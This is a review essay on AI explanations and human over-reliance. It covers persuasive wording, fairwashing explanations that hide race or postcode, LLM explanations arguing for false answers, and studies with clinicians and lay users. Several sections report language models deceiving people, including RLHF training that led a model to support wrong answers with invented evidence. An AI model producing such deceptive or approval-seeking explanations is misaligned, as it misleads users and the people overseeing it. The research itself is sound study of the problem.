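Giving an explanation in stages, which designers call progressive disclosure, can avoid the choice between too little and too much. The loan officer might first see "rejected mainly because of two missed payments", then open a list of all the factors, and then look at how the model weighed each one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. Kulesza and colleagues suggest layers that lead from a concrete example to an explanation of the whole system, but neither group tested its suggestion.

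Some evidence supports starting with simple explanations. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which simplified feedback helped people at first because it let them form rules of thumb about the system. Giving more detail on request requires interactive explanations, and the survey found mixed results for these. In one experiment, 199 people understood an algorithm for predicting graduate admissions better with interactive displays than with static ones, but other experiments did not produce the same result.

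*Less or More* (2025) tested shorter explanations for very small screens. Full-text explanations delayed people's choices more than twice as much as structured ones (4.6 versus 1.9 in the statistical model). Both improved understanding by similar amounts. A third version, which showed the structured explanation adaptively, had similar results. These findings support showing a brief explanation first, but people did not request the detail themselves, so the study did not test explanation in stages.

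*Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) proposes a system that starts with a plain-language summary. Users can then open the passages behind the summary, followed by a ranking of the factors. The planned evaluation will measure understanding, trust, effort and willingness to rely on the system, but not whether people catch more of its mistakes.

That matters because people may stop at the first layer, just as people in the fact-checking experiment were less likely to open all the evidence when they had a written rationale. If the officer reads "two missed payments" and looks no further, she will miss anything that appears only in the next layer.

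## Can explanations be used to mislead people?

If a loan officer reads only "rejected because of two missed payments", whoever chose those words controls what she knows about the decision. That could be a software company that wants the bank to buy its model, or a bank that doesn't want to disclose that postcodes affected the decision. An explanation can mislead her by using persuasive wording, leaving something out or giving reasons for a false answer, and it can do so even when nobody intends it to.

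### Persuasive wording

The mildest case is an explanation that gives the AI's real answer but is worded like a sales pitch. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested whether such wording sways people. The researchers divided 320 people into four groups of 80. One group saw only an AI's prediction, and the other three also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. Half of each group judged whether people had high incomes, and the other half whether school students had passed a course. Everyone made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right. The language model GPT-4o made the predictions and wrote all the explanations, which were fairly similar in length and difficulty.

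The researchers expected more persuasive wording to make people follow the AI more often and become less accurate, but it did neither. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = .44). People relied on the AI more when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction (p = .03). The evidence for an increase was weaker with persuasive explanations (p < .09), and the increase seemed to taper off with extremely persuasive ones. Adding an explanation therefore affected reliance more than making it more persuasive did, perhaps because people recognised the attempt to persuade them. Morrison and colleagues varied how assertive their bird descriptions were and also found no significant effect of wording.

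The researchers' unplanned analyses found other signs of harm besides people's poorer ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. People who saw the extremely persuasive version took much longer to decide, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared. About 23% of people in the two persuasive groups were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31% in the other two groups, but this difference was not significant.

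The extreme version contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from subtler persuasion. People also found out after every decision whether the AI had been right, which probably made them harder to persuade.

### Leaving out what matters

An explanation can mislead readers by omitting inputs they would object to, even if it uses no persuasive language. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested this in *How do I fool you?* with law students and a model for bail decisions. The model predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if a US court released them before trial.

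Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider whether the defendant had previously been in jail or failed to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students most wanted. The model was a short set of rules, so the researchers could show it to some students and check that the students would reject it.

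The researchers also produced three explanations, each a set of rules that imitated the model's answers. Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of these explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Fidelity (answers matching the model's) | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
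| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Nearly everyone who saw race and gender in the rules rejected the model, while most of those who didn't see them accepted it. The researchers had warned all the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently had little effect. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but both figures are too far above 9.1% for chance to explain the gap.

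The misleading explanations had high fidelity because other inputs could stand in for race and gender, just as missed payments could stand in for the postcode in the bank's simple rule. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that if an acceptable input and a forbidden one always have the same value, an explanation that names only the acceptable input can have perfect fidelity to a model that uses only the forbidden one.

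The overlap doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the postcode decides the bank model's answer for a share f of applicants, and an explanation without the postcode still gets a share c of those answers right by using other inputs. If it matches the model for everyone else:

fidelity = 1 − f(1 − c)

If a bank's model decides 20 of 100 applications by postcode, an explanation based on income and renting could match 18 of those 20 decisions and all of the other 80, giving it a fidelity of 98%. If it matched only 10 of the 20, its fidelity would still be 90%. The bank could truthfully report either figure while hiding that postcode decided one application in five.

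Someone with access to the model could expose the omission by changing only the postcode and seeing whether the decision changes. A rejected applicant can't do this, so they depend on the bank to tell them that the postcode mattered.

Letting people ask their own questions about a model may make them harder to mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one trusted it. That is close to the 9.1% who trusted the model after seeing its real rules, but six people are too few to show that the method works.

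### Explanations that argue for false answers

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, people saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

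Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw an explanation written by the language model GPT-3. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported the headline with details of a nationwide bus tour.

| | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of a deceptive explanation |
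|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

Both further effects were statistically significant. For both true and false headlines, the verdict accounted for about 70% of the total shift and the explanation for the rest. Similarly, in Khanna and colleagues' experiment with medical students, wrong advice caused most of the harm.

An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that 289 people saw only verdicts and 300 saw explanations. Another 610 people rated trivia statements. Those results need caution because one of the paper's examples treats the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true, but flight recorders are bright orange.

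#### Are deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones?

Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that ratings had more room to change in the direction of the deceptive explanations. For example, someone who already believes a true headline can't raise their rating much when an honest AI agrees, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive AI disagrees.

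Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made a more even comparison in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers had told the model to argue either for or against the theory.

The models substantially raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory when they argued for it and lowered it when they argued against it, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive. People who heard the case for a conspiracy also rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI. But large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for one. These were conversations, so they may have been more persuasive than a short explanation beside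 an answer.

#### What limited the deception

Deceptive explanations were less convincing when their logic was faulty. An explanation is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its claims are true. For example, "the airport was closed all Tuesday" would establish that no flight left on Tuesday, but "the airport has a poor safety record" would not. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = .02).

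Danry and colleagues suggest that lessons in logic could therefore help people resist deception, but the results for true headlines don't support this. Belief in true headlines was also lower with invalid explanations, by 0.31 points. Because the deception was meant to lower belief in these headlines, people moved further in the intended direction. The difference could be due to chance (p = .13), but it gives no sign that people were spotting the faulty logic. Invalid arguments may have made them doubt any headline, true or false.

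People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting the AI's wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by verdicts given without explanations, but adding explanations did not significantly widen the gap between them and people who trusted AI less.

People who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines accompanied by deceptive AI explanations. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be the cause. But people rated their knowledge after reading the AI's explanation, so the explanation itself may have made them feel well informed.

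### Do people trust explained wrong answers as much as right ones?

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, describe how an attacker could use an AI system's explanations against its users. The attacker can't change the AI's answers but can change how the system explains them, so that people keep trusting the system when it is wrong.

In one study, 205 people saw an AI's answers to 40 exam-style questions from a wide range of subjects. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and a language model explained all of them. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had mainly based their rating on. In about 65% of cases, they said the explanation. Average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which is not a significant difference (p = .253).

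The result was different in several other parts of the data:

| Part of the data | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| People relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| People relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
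| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

People trusted wrong answers much less when the question was easy, when they drew on their own knowledge, or when the subject called for reasoning they could follow. In medicine and business, and on hard questions generally, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. This fits the evidence that people catch an AI's mistakes mainly when they can check its answer or already know the right one.

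The nearly equal scores of 4.53 and 4.59 make people seem worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were overall. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would probably say they had relied on their own knowledge, which would exclude that answer from the comparison. Across all the questions, people trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than right ones.

Fan and colleagues' study also can't show that the explanations worked as an attack. They used the same templates to explain right and wrong answers, so they compared right answers with wrong ones rather than manipulative explanations with ordinary ones. No participants saw answers without explanations. To separate the effect of framing from the effect of correctness, they would have needed to show both right and wrong answers with both plain and manipulative explanations. The result does suggest that people who rely on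 an explanation can barely tell from it whether the answer is right.

The experiment provides better evidence about style, because the survey software assigned styles at random. In nearly every subject, people trusted explanations more when they included citations or statistics. They also generally trusted a neutral tone more than flattery or sympathy. Text that resembles ordinary expert advice seems to persuade people more easily than an obvious attempt to win them over. This is consistent with the weak effect of extremely persuasive wording on reliance.

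Fan and colleagues also rank combinations of styles by how well each preserved trust in wrong answers. This ranking is much less reliable because they tested 126 combinations, and some would have ranked near the top by chance.

### Misleading explanations that nobody intended

A language model can produce a convincing explanation of a wrong answer without anyone telling it to deceive. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims were difficult because people had written them to fool others. One group had no help, another read ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third read an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages. Each explanation included the model's verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims.

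| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| AI's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |

The first two groups didn't see the AI's verdict, so their figures show how people did on the same kinds of claims without it. People who read explanations were about as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and they took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But when the AI was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that the text looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted the AI.

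Whether the explanations are a good substitute for the passages depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 19 points when it was wrong. These effects cancel when:

8p = 19(1 − p), so p = 19 / 27 ≈ 70%

GPT-3.5 was only slightly above that level on these claims, so the two kinds of help were about equally effective. Explanations from a more accurate AI would probably help more on average but still mislead people when the AI was wrong. The groups were small. None saw the verdict without an explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the harm the explanations caused. Si and colleagues also found that presenting arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance.

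### Training models to win approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. If people approve of answers that merely look right, this could reward a model for producing convincing mistakes.

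Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in that time. In the second, the model wrote computer programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one.

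The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. Scores for the first came from a model that imitated people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and scores for the second came from a model of people's general preferences between chatbot answers. Scores for the programs depended on two simple tests.

| Task and source of scores | Rise in approval | Approval of wrong answers |
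|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | From 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | From 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | Up by 18.3 points |

The training made the answers more convincing but barely more accurate. On the story questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtle reasoning errors. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary training could teach a model to mislead people even if its developers didn't intend it.

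Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and found serious problems with the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR 2026). In the story task, the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

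Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three settings, the story questions with general preferences. They used a newer model, made the set-up more realistic and supplied the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer scored higher while becoming less accurate.

The missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. When the researchers cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. The effect seems to depend on details of the set-up that they did not identify. They also did not rerun the programming task, where they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

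The criticism undermines the claim that standard training produces this effect, although Chandna and colleagues still think the general risk is real. They did not repeat the part of the study with human evaluators, so the criticism doesn't overturn those results. A model trained to impress a judge that couldn't see the story also became better at convincing people who could see it but had only three minutes to check.

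## Do experts judge explained advice better than lay people?

Most of the people in these experiments were online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks for small sums. Experts sometimes resist wrong advice better, but explanations have rarely helped them do so. Most of the evidence on experts comes from medicine. Expertise should make people harder to mislead, because they catch an AI's mistakes mainly when they already know the answer or can check it. A doctor reading a chest X-ray, for example, has years of training and usually forms her own view of the case.

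### Clinicians and a heatmap that was plainly wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether clinicians notice when a heatmap shows that a model is using the wrong information. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read short cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

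Two cases had no AI ratings, as a baseline. In six more, an AI gave its own rating for each disease. Three of these used a standard model, and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the researchers' university, that one biased model rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older. Of the participants, 226 also saw a heatmap over the X-ray, and 231 saw only the ratings.

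| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as signs of low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team thought these heatmaps were obviously wrong and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. The heatmaps improved accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points below their accuracy without AI.

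This should have been close to the best case for explanations, because the flaw was visible and the readers had medical training, but that training doesn't necessarily teach people to read a heatmap. Malcom and Smith report a similar point from Jabbour, that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means. Some readers may also have ignored the heatmaps, and the accuracy figures don't show who ignored them and who misread them.

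The losses with the biased models were much larger than the gains with the standard one. Without heatmaps, the loss was about four times the gain (11.3 / 2.9). Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have. The study was an online survey of clinicians who were younger than average, so clinicians with more experience, or with a real patient in front of them, might have been more careful.

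### When the advice is always right

Some experiments with doctors had more favourable results, but the AI's advice in them was always correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 223 physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis. The physicians were 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in it. The researchers told all the physicians that the advice came from an AI or from an experienced radiologist. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that had led to the diagnosis.

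Non-radiologists were 5.7 percentage points more accurate with arrows (p = .042), and radiologists were 3.4 points more accurate (p = .120). This doesn't establish that explanations help non-specialists more, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other can occur without a real difference between the groups, and the published model of accuracy doesn't test for one. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were already right on most cases, and the arrows seemed to help them too on the hardest case.

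All the suggested diagnoses were correct, and the researchers counted an answer as accurate if the physician agreed with the suggestion. A physician who accepted every suggestion without looking at the X-ray would have scored 100%. The result can't show whether the arrows improved physicians' judgement or just made them more willing to accept any advice. Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because they wanted to test an ideal adviser, and because one or two mistakes in only eight cases might have led physicians to dismiss the adviser. Their earlier experiment used the same cases but included some wrong advice, which physicians often failed to reject.

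*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) has the same gap. It also used only cases with correct advice, and it acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired people's performance.

### Confidence and accuracy among specialists

Explanations can make specialists more confident without making them clearly more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in magnified photographs. The clinicians first worked alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists use, such as thick branched lines, and outlined them on the photograph.

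With melanomas and moles weighted equally, the clinicians' accuracy was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% when an explanation was added. The gain from the explanation was not statistically significant (p = .34). Yet the explanation raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's by about 18%, both clearly significant. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often with the explanation. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although that increase could be due to chance (p = .126).

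Everyone rated the same images twice, first with plain diagnoses and then with explained ones, so part of the rise in confidence may have come from seeing an image again. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), a later experiment with 76 dermatologists, did find a significant gain of 2.8 points over an AI without explanations. The two results are compatible with a small benefit, which may be real when explanations name features dermatologists can look for themselves.

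In the first melanoma experiment, clinicians with more experience of this kind of image gained slightly more from the explanations, while those who rarely worked with such images did best with the AI's diagnosis alone. The pattern in the X-ray experiment was the opposite. The difference may be due to the type of explanation. An arrow shows a non-specialist where to look, which a radiologist often knows already, whereas a list of skin features may be useful only to someone who can recognise them. This reason is tentative, because the correlation between experience and benefit in the melanoma experiment was weak (0.2).

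Confidence can also stay the same while accuracy falls. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). The clinicians made five choices alone and twelve with a simulated AI, whose top recommendation was a poor choice in a third of cases. Some recommendations came with a placebo explanation, which said only that the AI had used the patient's diagnostic codes. Others came with four facts from the patient's history, or with prescribing rules such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

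| Explanation | Score with a right recommendation | Score with a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without AI, the clinicians averaged 0.357. Wrong recommendations lowered this to 0.299 overall, but average confidence barely changed, from 3.67 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. Clinicians rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful, so they had some sense that something was wrong.

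Clinicians scored lowest when wrong recommendations were explained with facts from the patient's history, significantly worse than with no AI. Jacobs and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations can make over-reliance worse. They may be right, but the fairer comparison is with wrong recommendations that had no explanation, and the intervals for those two scores (0.214 to 0.310 and 0.250 to 0.345) overlap heavily. The table better supports a weaker conclusion, that none of the explanations restored the accuracy clinicians had without AI.

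The clinicians also made little use of good advice. They would have scored 0.667 by always taking the AI's top recommendation, but they averaged 0.356 with its help, almost exactly what they scored alone. It is unclear how much of this was a mistake, because the right antidepressant is harder to establish than the right answer to a logic question. The clinicians also evidently disagreed a lot with the five specialists, since choosing a merely fair drug every time would have scored 0.5.

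### What the clinical reviews count

Reviews of these experiments count different numbers of studies, partly because they include different kinds of studies. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies of explanations for medical images. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies of trust. In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies of medical AI with at least 30 participants each, 19 of which examined explanations.

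| Review | Effect on trust | Effect on clinicians' performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ud Din and colleagues | Higher in 24 of 33, mixed in 7, none in 1, lower in 1 | Better in 23 of 34, mixed in 6, none in 4, worse in 1 |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Higher in 5 of 10, both ways in 2, none or unclear in 3 | Not reviewed |
| Jackson and colleagues | Higher in 4, none in 3, lower in 3 | Better in 5 of 13, none in 6, worse in 2 |

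The figure of 23 out of 34 probably overstates how useful explanations are. Ud Din and colleagues allowed comparisons with no AI at all, so some of the benefit comes from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. One of their examples of a positive effect is an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. The surgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. Of the decisions the surgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% changed for the worse.

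The imaging studies were also small. About two-thirds (33 of 51) had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. They report the most consistent benefits from explanations that use examples, such as similar cases or counterfactual images. But their strongest support for this is an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, which is weak evidence of how doctors would respond.

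Counting how many studies found an effect on trust also takes judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues list the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues as showing no effect on trust. But physicians in that experiment rated advice with arrows 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale of quality (p = .001), and one of the four questions that made up the rating was about trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that higher trust isn't always good. In one of the ten studies they reviewed, explanations made doctors and pharmacists more willing to accept an AI's chemotherapy recommendations but didn't help them identify the wrong ones.

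#### How many studies tested wrong advice?

Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from an AI's mistakes. Two found that explanations protected them, two found that explanations did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found protection used formats designed to make doctors think harder about the case. In one of the studies where explanations failed to protect clinicians, ten clinicians went along with the AI in 86% of the cases that researchers had deliberately chosen because the AI got them wrong.

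Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 13 reported separate results for right and wrong advice. Others may have included wrong advice but reported only an average, which can hide offsetting effects, as it did in the experiments with lay people. In three of the 13, explanations lowered performance when the AI was wrong. More encouragingly, clinicians in two studies trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice.

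There is also little evidence on how written rationales affect experts. Doctors increasingly use language models, but according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), most earlier research measured whether the diagnoses were correct and neglected how the explanations influenced physicians. The experiment by Khanna and colleagues measured the influence of explanations, but on students.

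### People who are experts in AI

Even data scientists, who build models, can misread explanations of them. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) observed 11 data scientists using standard explanation tools and surveyed 197 more. These tools chart feature attributions, and data scientists use them to look for faults in a model before anyone relies on it. Many participants trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

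These participants were checking models rather than deciding individual cases, so we can't infer from the result how often they would follow wrong advice. It does show that people with technical training can still misread explanations. Their mistakes may also affect more people than one doctor's misreading, since a data scientist who misses a fault in a model passes it on to everyone who uses it.

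In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar. Yet the more familiar clinicians rated the recommendations as more helpful, felt more confident and chose slightly less accurately. Following an AI less often is therefore not evidence of better judgement, at least when two-thirds of its recommendations are right. The groups at the two extremes had only 40 and 45 people, who rated their own familiarity, so other differences between them could explain much of the gap.

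### What expertise protects against

Specialists tend to be more sceptical of AI than other clinicians. Jackson and colleagues found lower trust, or lower ratings of the AI's helpfulness, among experts in four of the five studies that compared them with other clinicians. The effect on behaviour was less consistent. Experts followed the AI less often in four studies, but seven found no clear relationship between expertise and following the AI.

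Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. The most likely reason is that they more often know the right answer already. This protection comes from skill at the task, so it would work even if the advice came without an explanation. It should be weaker on hard cases than on routine ones, because experts are less sure of the answer and have more reason to ask for help. Experts also lose out if they dismiss good advice just as readily, as the prescribers seem to have done.

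There is much less evidence that experts use explanations to detect errors. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about breast X-rays. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with figures for relevant features reduced their reliance on the AI's wrong suggestions. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. The birdwatchers in Morrison and colleagues' experiment were also experts, and they too gave up correct answers more often when the AI's pictures fitted its wrong answer.

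None of the clinical experiments gave lay people the same task, since most couldn't attempt it. The only comparisons are between more and less specialised clinicians, or between doctors in one experiment and volunteers in another. These can show that persuasive wrong answers sometimes mislead doctors, but not how much more resistant doctors are than untrained people.

### Evidence from working clinics

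Only four of the 51 imaging studies tested explanations during real or nearly real care. In one, 45 emergency physicians received an AI's readings of chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, with heatmaps, during their normal work. The AI was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, at three centres, clinicians became significantly better at grading narrowed neck arteries with help from an AI that explained its output. In a third, at six hospitals, 46 clinicians considered most explanations of pregnancy scans useful, but this finding does not show whether the explanations affected care.

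Jackson and colleagues also cite deployments of medical AI in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patient outcomes did not change. In the surveys, however, the greater danger was that doctors followed wrong advice. Doctors may be less willing to defer when they have a real patient and legal responsibility for the decision than when they are judging invented cases, so the surveys may overstate over-reliance and understate under-reliance. But the deployments differed from the surveys in many other ways, and whether doctors act on AI advice at all is a separate question from whether explanations help them decide when to follow it.

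Interviews suggest that clinicians set their own limits on relying on AI. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model that suggests which treatment a patient needs. The psychologists liked seeing how uncertain the model was, and which questionnaire answers counted for and against its suggestion. They were willing to rely on it for low-risk screening before an interview if it flagged any risk of suicide, and they wanted continuing evidence of its performance. They worked with synthetic patient records, and the study did not measure whether their decisions improved.

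None of the imaging studies followed clinicians over a long period, so it is unknown whether they get better at reading explanations with practice or stop looking at them. Ud Din and colleagues also found almost no measurement of what happened to patients.

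## Which designs reduce over-trust, and what do they cost?

Formats that make clinicians think harder have protected some of them from an AI's mistakes. Other researchers have tried forced pauses, arguments against the AI's answer, warnings, and systems that give no answer. Most of these designs lead people to reject more incorrect advice, but many also lead them to reject more correct advice, slow them down, or annoy them. The final decisions are often no more accurate.

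### The price of extra caution

Suppose a new screen makes the loan officer reject more of the model's advice, both right and wrong. By the formula for team accuracy, the better the model, the harder it is for her to gain from this. For each extra percentage point of the right advice she rejects, she has to reject at least 2.3 more points of the wrong advice to avoid losing accuracy if the model is right 70% of the time, 9 if it is right 90% of the time, and 19 if it is right 95% of the time. The AIs in the experiments on these designs were right in only about 50% to 75% of cases, so a design that just broke even there would lower accuracy with a better model. A bank might still want that design if one bad loan costs far more than several lost customers.

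### Making people think first

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements, a technique psychologists call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained its substitutes by how much carbohydrate they would save and how similar they would taste.

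Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
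| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected, but overall accuracy barely changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, that small loss offset most of the gain. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the results don't show which one is best.

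People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though neither difference was significant. Across the experiment, the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to give the lowest ratings for trust and preference. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between how well a design works and how readily people accept it. Part of the pattern may arise because people who trust an AI more follow more of its mistakes, whichever design they use.

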